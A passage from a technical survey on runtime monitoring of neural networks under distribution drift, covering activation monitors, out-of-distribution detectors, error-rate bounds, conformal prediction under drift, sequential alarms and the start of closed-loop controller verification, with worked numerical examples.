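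Two propositions state what the boxes guarantee. First, the monitor never rejects an image used to build it. Second, if the boxes have converged, meaning that no further image of a known class would enlarge them, the monitor accepts every correct answer, so an alarm always means that the image does not belong to the predicted class. But no finite set of images can confirm convergence, and boxes that have converged for clear weather may not have converged for fog. Acceptance guarantees even less, since an image of something entirely new can fall inside a box. The experiments tested detection of new classes by training a network on some of a dataset's classes and showing it the rest. They did not test drift within the known classes.

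Such a monitor can do more than estimate when engineers combine it with a proof. The tutorial *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) describes how to split the network at the monitored layer. A verifier proves that no combination of values inside the box can lead the remaining layers to an unsafe output. During operation, the monitor determines exactly whether the current values lie in the box.

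Suppose the training inputs for the two-unit network in the worked example fill the square within 0.1 of (0.5, 0.5). The two units then output values in [0.8, 1.2] and [0, 0.2], so y is at least 0.6 for any input that keeps both units in these ranges. The pair (0.1, 0.9) lies far outside the square, but the units output 1.0 and 0 for it, so the monitor accepts it and the proof applies. The drifted pair (0.5, −0.1) produces 0.4 and 0.6 and raises an alarm. The pair (0.9, 0.9) also raises an alarm, although the network's output for it is fine.

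This avoids the pixel boxes and the need to verify the whole network, and the guarantee holds under any drift that the monitor accepts. But such a proof can only exclude outputs that are unsafe whatever the picture shows, such as a steering angle beyond a fixed limit. It can't establish that the angle suits the road in front of the car, because the ranges are the only information the verifier has about the picture.

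### What the provably robust monitor proves

Activation monitors raise many false alarms in practice. In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng (2020) reports that tiny changes in daylight could trigger a monitor tested on a laboratory race track, although nothing unusual had happened. He considers a false-alarm rate of 1% unacceptable for autonomous driving.

He addresses this by doing some verification while building the monitor. For each training image, he considers all versions in which each value, either at the input or at a chosen inner layer, changes by at most Δ. Interval arithmetic then gives a range guaranteed to contain each monitored unit's output on all these versions, and the monitor stores that range instead of a single value. In the on-off variant, if the change could switch a unit on or off, either state counts as a match. For the two-unit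 network, a monitor built from the single training input (0.5, 0.5) with Δ = 0.1 stores the ranges [0.8, 1.2] and [0, 0.2], the same as if the training data had filled the whole square.

The theorem is that the monitor never raises an alarm on a new input if some training input is within Δ of it in every value.

The theorem doesn't cover inputs farther than Δ from the training inputs, so even a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. The robust ranges always contain the ordinary ones, so the new monitor raises an alarm only when the old one would, and any loss of detection has to be measured. The theorem also rules out alarms for changes within Δ that make the network fail. If Δ is 0.05, uniformly brightening a training image by 0.05 cannot raise an alarm, even if the network misclassifies the result.

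On the race track, false alarms fell from 0.62% to 0.125% of normal inputs. Cheng reports that detection of darkness, a construction site and ice on the track stayed "roughly the same", but gives no rate. He also found that some monitors with no false alarms hardly ever gave a warning.

### Scores for unfamiliarity

Most out-of-distribution detectors come from machine learning and make no use of verification. The simplest read the network's confidence. A classifier computes a score sᵢ for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into numbers that add up to 1:

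pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The detector raises an alarm if the largest class probability pᵢ is too low. However, networks often assign high probabilities to inputs unlike their training data. In the tutorial by Cheng and colleagues, a network trained on handwritten digits was given 10,000 pictures of clothing, and it assigned a digit with a confidence of at least 0.95 to about 4,000 of them. Entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, uses all the probabilities instead of only the largest, but it has the same problem because overconfident predictions have low entropy.

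ODIN divides every score by a constant T, the temperature, before applying softmax. Scores of 6, 2 and 1 give a top probability of 98% at T = 1 and 69% at T = 3. At low temperatures, nearly every image gets a top probability close to 100%. A higher temperature spreads these values out, making it easier for a threshold to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. ODIN also changes each image slightly in the direction that raises its top probability, because this tends to raise it more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. In the tutorial's example, temperature alone, with T = 3 and a threshold of 0.6, removed much of the clothing while maintaining performance on digits.

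Softmax also discards the overall level of the scores. Scores of 16, 12 and 11 produce exactly the same probabilities as 6, 2 and 1, although the network responded much more strongly in the first case. The energy score keeps this information by computing log Σ exp(sⱼ), which is about 16.0 for the first set and 6.0 for the second. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) compares the energy score with five other methods. ReAct refines the energy score by clipping unusually large values in the last layer before calculating the scores.

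Another family measures distance from the training data inside the network. The Mahalanobis distance of a layer's outputs v from their average μ is

d = √((v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ))

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the units vary together. Suppose two units each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The outputs (2, 2) and (2, −2) look equally ordinary if each unit is checked alone. Their Mahalanobis distances are about 2.1 and 8.9, because units that normally rise together have moved in opposite directions. A box monitor with wide ranges would accept both. The price is an assumption that the outputs follow a bell-shaped distribution, which the tutorial criticises as arbitrary.

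Researchers usually test detectors on a mix of two picture collections, one familiar to the network and one unfamiliar. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, Guérin and colleagues take unfamiliar pictures from CIFAR-100, which has different classes but a similar style, and from collections of house numbers and larger scenes. Researchers often summarize the results with the AUC, the share of familiar-unfamiliar pairs that the detector ranks correctly.

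A high AUC is much easier to reach when the two collections have little in common. In the experiment by Franco and colleagues, the detectors that ranked at least about 98% of pairs correctly only had to distinguish traffic signs from animals and vehicles, so their scores are little evidence of how they would handle a faded stop sign. Cheng and colleagues make a similar criticism of the example in their own tutorial, because clothing alone poorly represents everything that is not a digit.

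### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a detector catches 95% of drifted inputs and raises a false alarm on 5% of normal ones. If 1% of inputs have drifted, then out of 10,000 inputs:

1. 100 have drifted, and the detector catches 95 of them.
2. 9,900 are normal, and 495 of them raise an alarm.
3. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16%, are right.

In general, if a share π of inputs has drifted, the detection rate is t and the false-alarm rate is f, the share of alarms that are right is

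tπ / (tπ + f(1 − π))

The table holds the detection rate at 95% and varies everything else. The lowest false-alarm rate comes from Cheng's measurements on his race track, but his detection rate is unknown.

| False-alarm rate | 0.1% of inputs drifted | 1% drifted | 50% drifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 16% | 95% |
| 1% | 9% | 49% | 99% |
| 0.125% | 43% | 88% | 99.9% |

Reducing false alarms helps much more here than catching the last few drifted inputs, because perfect detection would raise the 16% only to 17%. The AUC does not reflect this problem, since it does not depend on how common drifted inputs are. A detector with the rates in the example would normally have an excellent AUC of 95% or more.

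For a camera that takes ten pictures a second, a false-alarm rate of 5% means one false alarm every two seconds on average. Even a rate of 0.125% means one every 80 seconds. Successive pictures are alike, so in practice the false alarms would come in bursts, but a car that braked for each burst would still be unusable and perhaps dangerous.

A detector can be useful even when its alarms are unreliable, because few of the inputs it accepts have drifted. Of the 9,410 inputs in the example that raise no alarm, only 5 have drifted, so drift among accepted inputs falls from 1% to about 0.05%. If the fallback takes little computation, as with a stored lookup table, this reduction may justify the false alarms. Alarms are also more reliable when drift is common, and drift often lasts for hours or months and affects a large share of the inputs during that time. In the last column of the table, where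 half the inputs have drifted, at least 95% of alarms are correct. Tests on whole data streams make use of such lasting drift.

Both replies work only if the 95% holds for the drift that actually occurs. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues recommend testing monitors on artificially altered data, and argue that this is easier than testing the network itself because a monitor outputs only yes or no. Such testing is sensible, but it measures the miss rate only for the alterations that testers thought of. In the same paper, Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't yet fully understand how widely these methods work.

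### When detection can be learned at all

A detector learns what is familiar from familiar examples alone. Fang, Li and colleagues study when that is enough in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which extends a 2022 conference paper. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough familiar data, gets as close as desired to the best possible detector. The same algorithm must do this for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration, at a rate that does not depend on the pair.

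"Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?" proves that no algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs for every possible pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions, because the two distributions may overlap. For example, a blurred picture could show either a known animal or an unknown one. The best detector accepts the picture if unknown animals are rare and rejects it if they are common. The training data contain only known animals and look the same in both cases, so no amount of data can show which detector is better.

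Detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap. For detectors built from ordinary fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues show that detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that a guarantee about unlimited data has little practical value. The more useful positive results restrict the distributions further. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable for images when the unfamiliar ones clearly differ from the familiar ones in both subject and style, and that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

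*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) finds that detection is learnable in more cases under a weaker definition, which lets the amount of data needed depend on the distribution. Even then, it is not enough that familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, which disproves a conjecture of Fang and colleagues. But detection becomes learnable if the two kinds of input are always more than some known distance τ apart. If the familiar inputs also fit inside a region of limited size, detection is learnable even under the stricter definition.

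Suppose every unfamiliar input is known to lie farther than τ from every familiar one. A detector that accepts an input if it lies within τ of a training example, and rejects it otherwise, will then never accept an unfamiliar input. Cheng's theorem, by contrast, rules out some false alarms but no misses. This detector's false alarms, meaning its rejections of familiar inputs, disappear only as the training examples fill the familiar region, which for images takes an enormous number of examples. If distance is the largest difference in any pixel and τ is 0.05, the detector would reject every MNIST test image, since Geng and colleagues found none that close to a training image.

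Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do well in practice because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties such as this gap. That seems right for animals among traffic signs, and distances inside a trained network may show a clearer gap than distances between pixels. But gradual drift leaves no gap for τ to measure. If a lens clouds over a little each week, its pictures start out indistinguishable from the training data and move away continuously. Fang and colleagues also define unfamiliar inputs as members of new classes, so their theorems do not directly cover much of what engineers call drift, such as a stop sign in fog, which still belongs to the same class.

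### Unfamiliar inputs or wrong answers

Guérin and colleagues object to the whole aim of detecting unfamiliar inputs. An operator wants to stop wrong answers, they argue, and a monitor should be judged by how many of the network's errors it catches. Familiarity is also hard to define. They brightened CIFAR-10 test images in steps and recorded a network's accuracy:

| Brightness factor | Accuracy |
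|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 93.7% |
| 2 | 80.4% |
| 3 | 55.2% |
| 4 | 37.9% |

No row marks where the pictures stop resembling the training data. A detector that perfectly separated the images at factor 2 from the originals would discard about four right answers for every wrong one.

To measure how much the choice of target matters, the team simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images by giving it the true origin of every image. They tested it on two networks with 27 sets of unfamiliar images, which included new classes, altered images and adversarial attacks. For new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases, because networks also make mistakes on familiar images. It missed more errors for altered images and attacks.

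The 7% understates the problem, since new classes are usually much rarer in use than in these experiments. Suppose 1% of incoming pictures show something new, and the network is wrong on 6.3% of familiar pictures, like the one in the table. Out of 10,000 pictures, it makes about 624 errors on familiar ones and 100 on new ones. A perfect detector of new classes would catch the 100 but miss the 624, which are 86% of all the errors.

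The choice of target also changed which monitors looked best. Box monitors were clearly the most cautious of the six methods when the team scored them on the errors they caught, but scoring them on unfamiliarity did not show this. Guérin and colleagues also found that leaving misclassified training images out when building a box monitor raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision. The monitors of 2018 and 2019 already left these images out.

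Henzinger and colleagues treat detecting new classes and predicting failures on known ones as complementary tasks, and a system can run a monitor for each. Unfamiliarity also matters in its own right for guarantees. At brightness factor 2, the error rate has tripled from 6.3% to 19.6%, so any bound established on the original pictures has probably failed. An alarm about the guarantee is therefore justified, even though most of the individual answers are still right.

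Guérin and colleagues seem to have the better argument about how to evaluate monitors, though. Researchers have labels for their test pictures, so they can easily count the errors a monitor catches. Operators need that number most, and researchers leave it out when they report only how well the monitor separates two collections of pictures.

### Drift that leaves the inputs unchanged

No detector of unfamiliar inputs can notice a change that affects only the correct answers. Let m(x) be 1 if a monitor raises an alarm on input x and 0 otherwise. Its alarm rate is

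Σ m(x) · P(x), summed over all inputs x

This formula does not include P(a | x), the probability that a is the correct answer for input x. If a new strain of a disease changes the right diagnosis for the same blood values, and the mix of blood values stays the same, the monitor raises as many alarms as before. Monitoring the network's inner layers doesn't help, because their outputs depend only on x. A monitor trained to predict errors also misses this change, because it learned which inputs led to errors before the change.

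In practice the two kinds of drift often occur together. A new strain may also bring in younger patients, and a detector could pick that up. But it would be responding to the patients' ages rather than to the strain itself, and it might raise the same alarm for a harmless change in who visits the clinic.

Extra measurements can sometimes reveal drift that a network's inputs do not show. The five inputs to the ACAS Xu networks would not show that other aircraft had become able to turn faster, but measuring their turn rates would. The tutorial by Cheng and colleagues lists related ways to catch errors without knowing the right answer, such as comparing several sensors, applying physical laws, and checking whether an object vanishes from one video frame to the next. Each works only if the system has a second source of information that the drift has not affected in the same way. For the blood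 test, that source may be a laboratory result that arrives a week after the network's diagnosis.

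## Error-rate guarantees under drift and how they are updated

Engineers can count a network's errors on test cases before deployment to obtain a statistical guarantee, such as "wrong at most 2% of the time". This guarantee holds only while new cases come from the same distribution as the test cases. If the distribution changes by a known amount, engineers can calculate how much the guarantee weakens. A program can also update the guarantee if correct answers keep arriving after deployment. For example, a laboratory result that arrives a week after the network's diagnosis is too late to correct it, but still lets the hospital count the network's errors.

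### How much drift can add to the error rate

Let P be the distribution of cases before a drift and Q the distribution afterwards, where a case z is an input together with its correct answer. The total variation distance between them is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(z) − Q(z)|, summed over all cases z

It runs from 0, when P and Q are identical, to 1, when they have no case in common. It also equals the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. "The network is wrong" is an event, so its probability can rise by at most TV(P, Q). The same holds for the average of any loss ℓ(z) between 0 and 1:

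average loss under Q − average loss under P = Σ ℓ(z) · (Q(z) − P(z)) ≤ TV(P, Q)

The sum is largest when ℓ is 1 wherever Q exceeds P and 0 elsewhere, and it then equals the distance.

At a distance of 0.1, an error rate of 2% can therefore rise to 12%. Real drift can come close to this limit. If a new design of road sign makes up 10% of a camera's pictures and the network gets every one of them wrong, the error rate becomes 0.9 × 2% + 10% = 11.8%.

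For photographs the bound is usually useless. If a camera's pictures all become brighter by 0.05, almost none of the new pictures is identical to one the camera could have produced before. The distance is then close to 1, and the bound allows the network to be wrong every time. Nobody can estimate the distance from samples either, because two collections of photographs hardly ever share a picture, even without drift.

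The Wasserstein distance takes account of how far each picture has moved. It pairs old pictures with new ones in the way that makes the average distance within pairs as small as possible:

W(P, Q) = the minimum, over all pairings, of the average of ‖x − x′‖

For the brighter camera, W(P, Q) is 2.77, the straight-line distance that each 32 × 32 colour picture moves. If each picture keeps its correct answer when it moves, and the loss changes by at most L (its Lipschitz constant) per unit of distance, then moving a picture by d raises its loss by at most L · d. The average loss therefore rises by at most L · W(P, Q).

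The error rate has no such L, because an answer switches from right to wrong at a single point. Engineers can instead use a penalty that is 1 when the right label does not lead, 0 when it leads by at least 1, and in between otherwise. The average penalty is never below the error rate. If the lead changes by at most 4 per unit of distance, as in the earlier example, L is 4 and a shift of 0.01 raises the average penalty by at most 4 percentage points. At a shift of 0.25 the allowed increase reaches 100 percentage points, which makes the bound useless, and the brighter camera's shift is eleven times as large.

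### Certified accuracy under changes of colour

Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, get much better bounds by measuring distance in terms of the drift itself. For colour changes, one unit of distance corresponds to doubling the intensity of red, green or blue, after which the program rescales the picture so that its brightest value is 1. Their classifier applies a random colour change to each incoming picture, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and then runs the network once. The proof takes four steps:

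1. Pair each old picture with a drifted version that has the same correct answer, so that the average distance within pairs is at most ε.
2. For two pictures at distance d, the randomly altered versions have distributions whose total variation distance is at most erf(d / (2√2 σ)), where erf is the error function from statistics.
3. By the total variation bound, the network's accuracy on the two pictures differs by no more than that.
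4. The curve of erf flattens as d grows, so the average over all pairs is at most erf(ε / (2√2 σ)).

With σ = 10, one of the settings in the paper, an average shift as large as doubling one colour lowers accuracy by at most 4 percentage points.

But noise of that size typically leaves one colour hundreds of times stronger than the next, so the network receives a nearly one-coloured picture. Kumar and colleagues also tried a cleaner version that keeps one colour channel at random and discards the other two. A colour shift then has no effect on what the network receives, and they certified 87.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under colour shifts of any size. Rotating all hues by a random angle gave 87.9% under any hue shift. These guarantees work by removing the information that the drift would have changed, which probably lowers accuracy by several points. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network in Guérin and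 colleagues' experiment was right 93.7% of the time.

The guarantee for brightness changes also depends heavily on the choice of distance. With pixel noise of σ = 1, the formula limits the loss from the brighter camera to 83 points. With the paper's brightness and saturation distance, and random changes spread over a range of 12, it limits the loss from adding a tenth of a picture's average brightness to every pixel to about 1 point.

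The method also takes little computation. One certificate for the whole distribution takes about 25 seconds to compute, and in use the network runs only once per picture, compared with up to 100,000 times for an ordinary smoothing certificate. But the guarantee covers only average accuracy, not individual answers.

The theorem also requires every drifted picture to be an exact colour-shifted version of an old one. If 1% of pictures show something else, the Wasserstein distance is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. This is easy to repair, since those pictures can add at most 1 percentage point to the error rate. Fog is harder to handle because nobody has a formula for it, and Kumar and colleagues leave weather to future work.

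### When small movements change the correct answer

A network can fail completely after a tiny shift in its inputs if the correct answers also change. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*. The inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct answer and the network's answer are both always 0. The drift then moves the inputs by an arbitrarily small amount but changes the correct answer to 1 for every input, so the error rate rises from 0 to 1.

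The network gives the same answer for every input, so its output isn't sensitive to anything, and the paper is misleading when it presents this as a case of uncontrolled sensitivity. The error rate rises only because the correct answers changed, and it would rise just as much if the inputs did not move.

A more serious problem is that the paper's main positive result is false as stated. The paper assumes that P(a | x), the relation between inputs and correct answers, stays the same. It then claims that the average loss rises by at most the Wasserstein distance between the old and new input distributions times a sensitivity that a verifier can compute from the network. Suppose the correct answer is always 1 for inputs above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and the network always answers 0. Before the drift, 99% of inputs are at 0.49 and 1% are at 0.51, and the drift reverses these shares. The inputs move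 by less than 0.02 on average and the network's sensitivity is zero, so the claimed bound implies an error rate of at most 1% after the drift, but the actual rate is 99%.

The proof wrongly assumes that two inputs have the same correct answer when it compares their losses. A valid bound needs another term for how quickly the correct answer changes between inputs, which a verifier cannot determine from the network's weights. Kumar and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring that each image's correct answer stay the same when drift changes the image. That is reasonable for a photo of a cat in different lighting, but much less so for a blood value that crosses a diagnostic threshold.

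### Conformal prediction and the coverage it loses

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. Suppose a network estimates the distance to the car ahead, and engineers want to be right 90% of the time:

1. Collect n new cases with known distances, say 99, and record the size of the network's error on each.
2. Take the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest error, where α is the tolerated share of misses. For α = 0.1 this is the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 1.5 metres.
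3. In use, report the network's estimate plus or minus 1.5 metres.

The guarantee requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning every ordering is equally likely. The new case's error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% probability of being among the 90 smallest. The guarantee holds however inaccurate the network is, though a bad network's intervals will be wide. A classifier gives a set of labels instead of an interval, such as "cat or dog".

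Drift breaks exchangeability, because recent cases no longer resemble old ones. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, show this on records of electricity use in Australia, where ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch. They also prove a limit on the loss. Give each old case i a fixed weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and use the weights when choosing the error in step 2. For independent cases, the coverage lost is at most

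Σ wᵢ · 2dᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distributions of case i and the new case. For one abrupt change this is looser than necessary. If all the old cases come from one distribution and the new case from another at distance 0.1, the argument about events shows that 90% coverage falls to 80% at worst, while this formula allows about 70%. Its advantage is that it also covers gradual drift, in which every case has its own distribution.

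With gradual drift, recent cases deserve more weight. A simple scheme gives the most recent case a weight of ρ, the one before it ρ², and so on. Suppose each step back in time adds 0.001 to the distance. With a long history, the formula gives the following limits:

| ρ | Total weight of old cases | Largest loss of coverage | Coverage target must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 19 | 3.8 points | 95% |
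| 0.98 | 49 | 9.8 points | 98% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 19.8 points | 99% |

The last column arises because the method treats the new case's unknown error as infinitely large and gives it a weight of 1. If the old cases have too little weight left, the interval must be infinite. Forgetting quickly limits the damage from drift but leaves too little data for a strict target. A guarantee of at most 2% misses requires ρ slightly above 0.98, and under this drift the miss rate could still reach about 12%.

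The true loss of coverage is often much smaller. Barber and colleagues prove a stronger version in which only the distribution of the errors matters, so if a camera becomes brighter but the network's errors stay the same size, coverage does not fall. Checking whether the errors have changed requires correct answers for data from after the drift.

Engineers can correct for drift that changes only the mix of inputs. Suppose the share of older patients at a hospital rises from 20% to 40%, and each age group otherwise stays the same. Giving each past case a weight of 2 if the patient is in the older group and 0.75 otherwise reproduces the new mix. Tibshirani and colleagues proved in 2019 that this reweighting restores the guarantee if P(a | x) is unchanged and the ratios of new to old input frequencies are known. These ratios are easy to find for two age groups, but for photographs nobody knows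 how much more common each possible picture has become.

### Prediction sets for a known limit on drift

If engineers know a limit on the drift but not its form, they can widen the sets in advance. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) applies such a method, developed by Cauchois and colleagues, to predict whether a robot or aircraft will break a safety rule. If the total variation distance is at most ε, the method replaces the (1 − α) point in the list of errors with the (1 − α + ε) point, plus a small correction for the number of cases. To guarantee 90% coverage at distances up to 0.05, it uses the 95% point.

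Widening the set can no longer preserve the guarantee once ε reaches α. A guarantee of at most 2% misses still holds at a distance of 0.01 if we use the 99% point, but at 0.02 no finite set is certain to be wide enough. The distance in the opening example was 0.1, so no amount of widening could restore its 2% guarantee.

The distance also depends heavily on what it compares. In one example, Zhao and colleagues simulate an F-16's height with random noise whose standard deviation rises from 3 to 3.5 feet. At any moment, the distance between the two height distributions is only about 0.07. But the noise is independent from moment to moment, so the distance between whole flights, with 106 readings taken one second apart, is at least 0.46. That is far too large for the example's miss rate of 20%. The method requires only a limit on the drift of one number, such as the prediction error, and that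 limit is usually smaller.

The method provides no way to check whether the limit on drift in the errors holds. To measure that drift, engineers need correct answers for data collected after the drift, and with enough of those they could recalibrate instead.

### Prediction sets that adjust after each miss

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, remove the need for any limit on the drift. Their method requires the correct answer after each prediction and adjusts the level αₜ at which it builds the next set:

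αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target miss rate, γ is a step size, and errₜ is 1 if the last set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise. A smaller αₜ gives a wider set. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.009 and a hit raises it by 0.001, so one miss cancels nine hits.

The level can never go far below 0 or above 1. Below 0, the set contains every possible answer, so the next prediction is a hit and the level rises. Above 1, the set is empty, so the next prediction is a miss and the level falls. The total of all the adjustments therefore stays limited, which forces the average miss rate towards α. After T steps it differs from α by at most

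(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

With a target and starting level of 0.1, a step of 0.01 and 10,000 steps, the bound is 0.91/100 = 0.0091. The overall miss rate therefore lies between 9.09% and 10.91% under any drift, even if an adversary chooses the data. With a target and starting level of 2%, and the same step size and number of steps, the miss rate could be as high as 2.99%.

This guarantee covers only the long-run average. After 100 steps the formula gives 0.91, which rules out almost nothing. Misses can also be consecutive. From a level of 0.1, the rule allows 12 in a row before the prediction set must contain every possible answer. In the extreme case, 900 hits in a row raise the level to 1, and 112 consecutive misses can follow. For a camera that takes ten pictures a second, that is a minute and a half without a miss, followed by 11 seconds of wrong answers.

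The bound also doesn't guarantee that the sets are useful. A program that repeatedly outputs the set of all possible answers nine times and then an empty set once has a miss rate of exactly 10%, but its sets contain no information. Raising γ to 0.1 tightens the bound from 0.0091 to 0.001 but makes the sets swing more widely between too large and too small, so the bound is a poor guide to choosing γ.

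In practice the method seems to behave better than these extremes. Gibbs and Candès predicted the daily volatility of stock prices with γ = 0.005 and measured coverage over periods of 500 trading days. The adaptive method's coverage varied about as much as chance would explain, while the fixed-level method failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 crisis. They chose to plot four of the twelve stocks because the fixed-level method clearly failed on them, but they reported that the adaptive method did well on all twelve.

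### Alarms that respond to errors

Adjusting the sets keeps the average miss rate on target, but an operator may also want an alarm when the network itself gets worse. A detector of unfamiliar inputs would go off for any visible drift, even if it was harmless. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that an alarm should not go off for benign drift, and that operators should be able to check continuously without causing more false alarms.

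Ordinary statistical tests don't meet the second requirement. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, repeated every week on new data, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead use confidence sequences. A program updates a range for the error rate after every labelled case, and all the ranges together have a chosen probability, such as 95%, of containing the true error rate every time. The program raises an alarm when the whole range lies above the tolerated rate.

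A closely related test, based on betting, is easy to work by hand. Suppose the guarantee is "wrong at most 2% of the time" and the monitor should catch drift that raises the rate to 12%. The monitor starts with imaginary capital of 1. It multiplies the capital by 12/2 = 6 each time the network is wrong and by 88/98 ≈ 0.898 each time it is right. If the true error rate is 2%, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 6 + 0.98 × 0.898 = 1, and for lower rates it is less than 1. Because the capital cannot grow on average while the error rate is at most 2%, an alarm set at 20 then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever going off, however long the monitor runs and however often somebody checks it.

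The delay before an alarm depends on how much worse the network has become. The table gives the smallest average delay, in labelled cases, when the drift is present from the start and the bets are tuned exactly to the new error rate.

| Error rate after the drift | Labelled cases before the alarm |
|---|---|
| 3% | 1,350 |
| 5% | 180 |
| 12% | 25 |

*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) similarly proves that its test has a shorter expected detection delay when the average loss rises more.

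If the drift starts later, this simple test is slower, because the capital shrinks while the network is working well. After 1,000 cases in which the network works well, the monitor needs nearly 600 more to regain the lost capital. The usual remedy is to reset the capital to 1 whenever it falls below 1. A false alarm then becomes certain eventually, so the guarantee has to cover the average time between false alarms instead of the chance of ever having one. If the alarm is set to go off when the capital reaches 100,000, false alarms are at least 100,000 cases apart on average, and the monitor catches a rise in the error rate to 12% after about 100 labelled cases.

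*WATCH* (2025) builds on conformal martingales, which track the capital from bets on the ranks of errors instead of on error rates. If the cases are exchangeable, each new error is equally likely to take any rank among the earlier ones, so the capital cannot grow on average, and growth is evidence of drift. *WATCH* uses a weighted version, which can allow for a mild change in the mix of inputs, as the reweighting for older patients does.

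### Averages that forget old cases

Many operators would prefer a running figure for the current error rate. A single wrong answer is little evidence of that rate, and an average over a year can hide a bad month. Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Discounted Sum Properties*, study averages in which each step away from a given moment multiplies a case's weight by a fixed factor below 1.

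Such an average can also include cases that come after the moment in question, which the monitor then has to wait for. The paper proves that no fixed delay is always long enough to decide exactly whether the average lies in a target range, because the average may be too close to the edge. If a small tolerance is allowed, a fixed delay is enough. With a factor of 0.99, a tolerance of 5 percentage points and only present and future cases counted, the monitor needs at most 229 further cases to reach a verdict.

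An average over past cases needs no such wait, but its statistical error never disappears, because old cases count for less and less and the effective amount of data stops growing. The paper's formula puts the 95% confidence margin on the underlying error rate at 9.6 percentage points with a factor of 0.99, 3.0 with 0.999 and 1.0 with 0.9999. A factor of 0.9999 effectively averages over about 10,000 cases, so the estimate reacts very slowly to drift. The paper proves that no method can do better by more than a constant factor without further assumptions. Such an assumption is natural when errors are rare. At an error rate near 2%, outcomes vary much less than the formula allows for, so the real margins could be several times smaller.

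These margins also apply to each verdict separately, so about 500 of 10,000 verdicts could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. Cano and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee, a 95% probability that every verdict in the run is right, but it requires wider margins. They tested the monitors on power use in data centres and on the fairness of a network's decisions, but not on model accuracy, which they mention as a motivation.

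### Why unlabelled data are not enough

All of the updating methods need correct answers. Like the detectors of unfamiliar inputs, a test that uses only inputs and outputs cannot detect a drift that changes P(a | x) but leaves P(x) unchanged. If the test has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm while the network is always right, it also has at most a 5% chance of an alarm after such a drift makes the network always wrong, however much data it collects.

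Ruling out such a drift requires assuming that P(a | x) is stable. Gokavarapu and colleagues acknowledge that unlabelled data cannot replace this assumption.

A small random sample of correct answers is enough to detect the drift, but it makes the delay longer. If experts check one case in a hundred, the network handles 2,500 cases before they have labelled the 25 needed to notice a rise to 12%, and it gets about 300 of those 2,500 wrong. If each answer also takes a week to arrive, as in the hospital, the alarm comes a week later. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) is one of several works that combine a few correct answers with many machine predictions of them, which can reduce the number of expert checks needed. The sample has to be random, because if experts check only the cases that look strange, the error rate they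 find is a poor estimate of the rate for the rest. For a road camera, there is often nobody to check the answers, and any check would come too late for a moving car.

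## Verified controllers with drifting sensors

When a network steers a car, each steering command changes what the sensors pick up next, so one bad reading can affect everything that follows. A proof about such a system has to cover the whole loop of sensor, network and vehicle, which is called closed-loop verification. The proof shows that the vehicle stays out of danger for a set time, as long as the sensor's errors stay within a stated limit. Sensor drift can push the errors past that limit.

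### How a proof about a moving system works

The proof needs four ingredients:

1. A set X₀ of starting states. A state is a list of numbers, such as position, speed and heading.
2. Equations of motion, xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ), which give the next state from the current state and the steering command.
3. A description of the sensor. In the simplest case the reading is yₖ = xₖ + vₖ, where the error vₖ is never larger than a bound b.
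4. The controller, uₖ = h(yₖ), which is usually the network.

The verifier computes a set X₁ that contains every state the system could reach after one step, then computes X₂ from X₁, and continues to the last step. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe through the last step. The sets have to be simple shapes, so each is somewhat too large, and the excess tends to grow with each step.

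Suppose a car drives along a corridor and must stay within 25 cm of the centre line. At each step the controller cancels half of the offset it measures, so

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − yₖ/2 = xₖ/2 − vₖ/2

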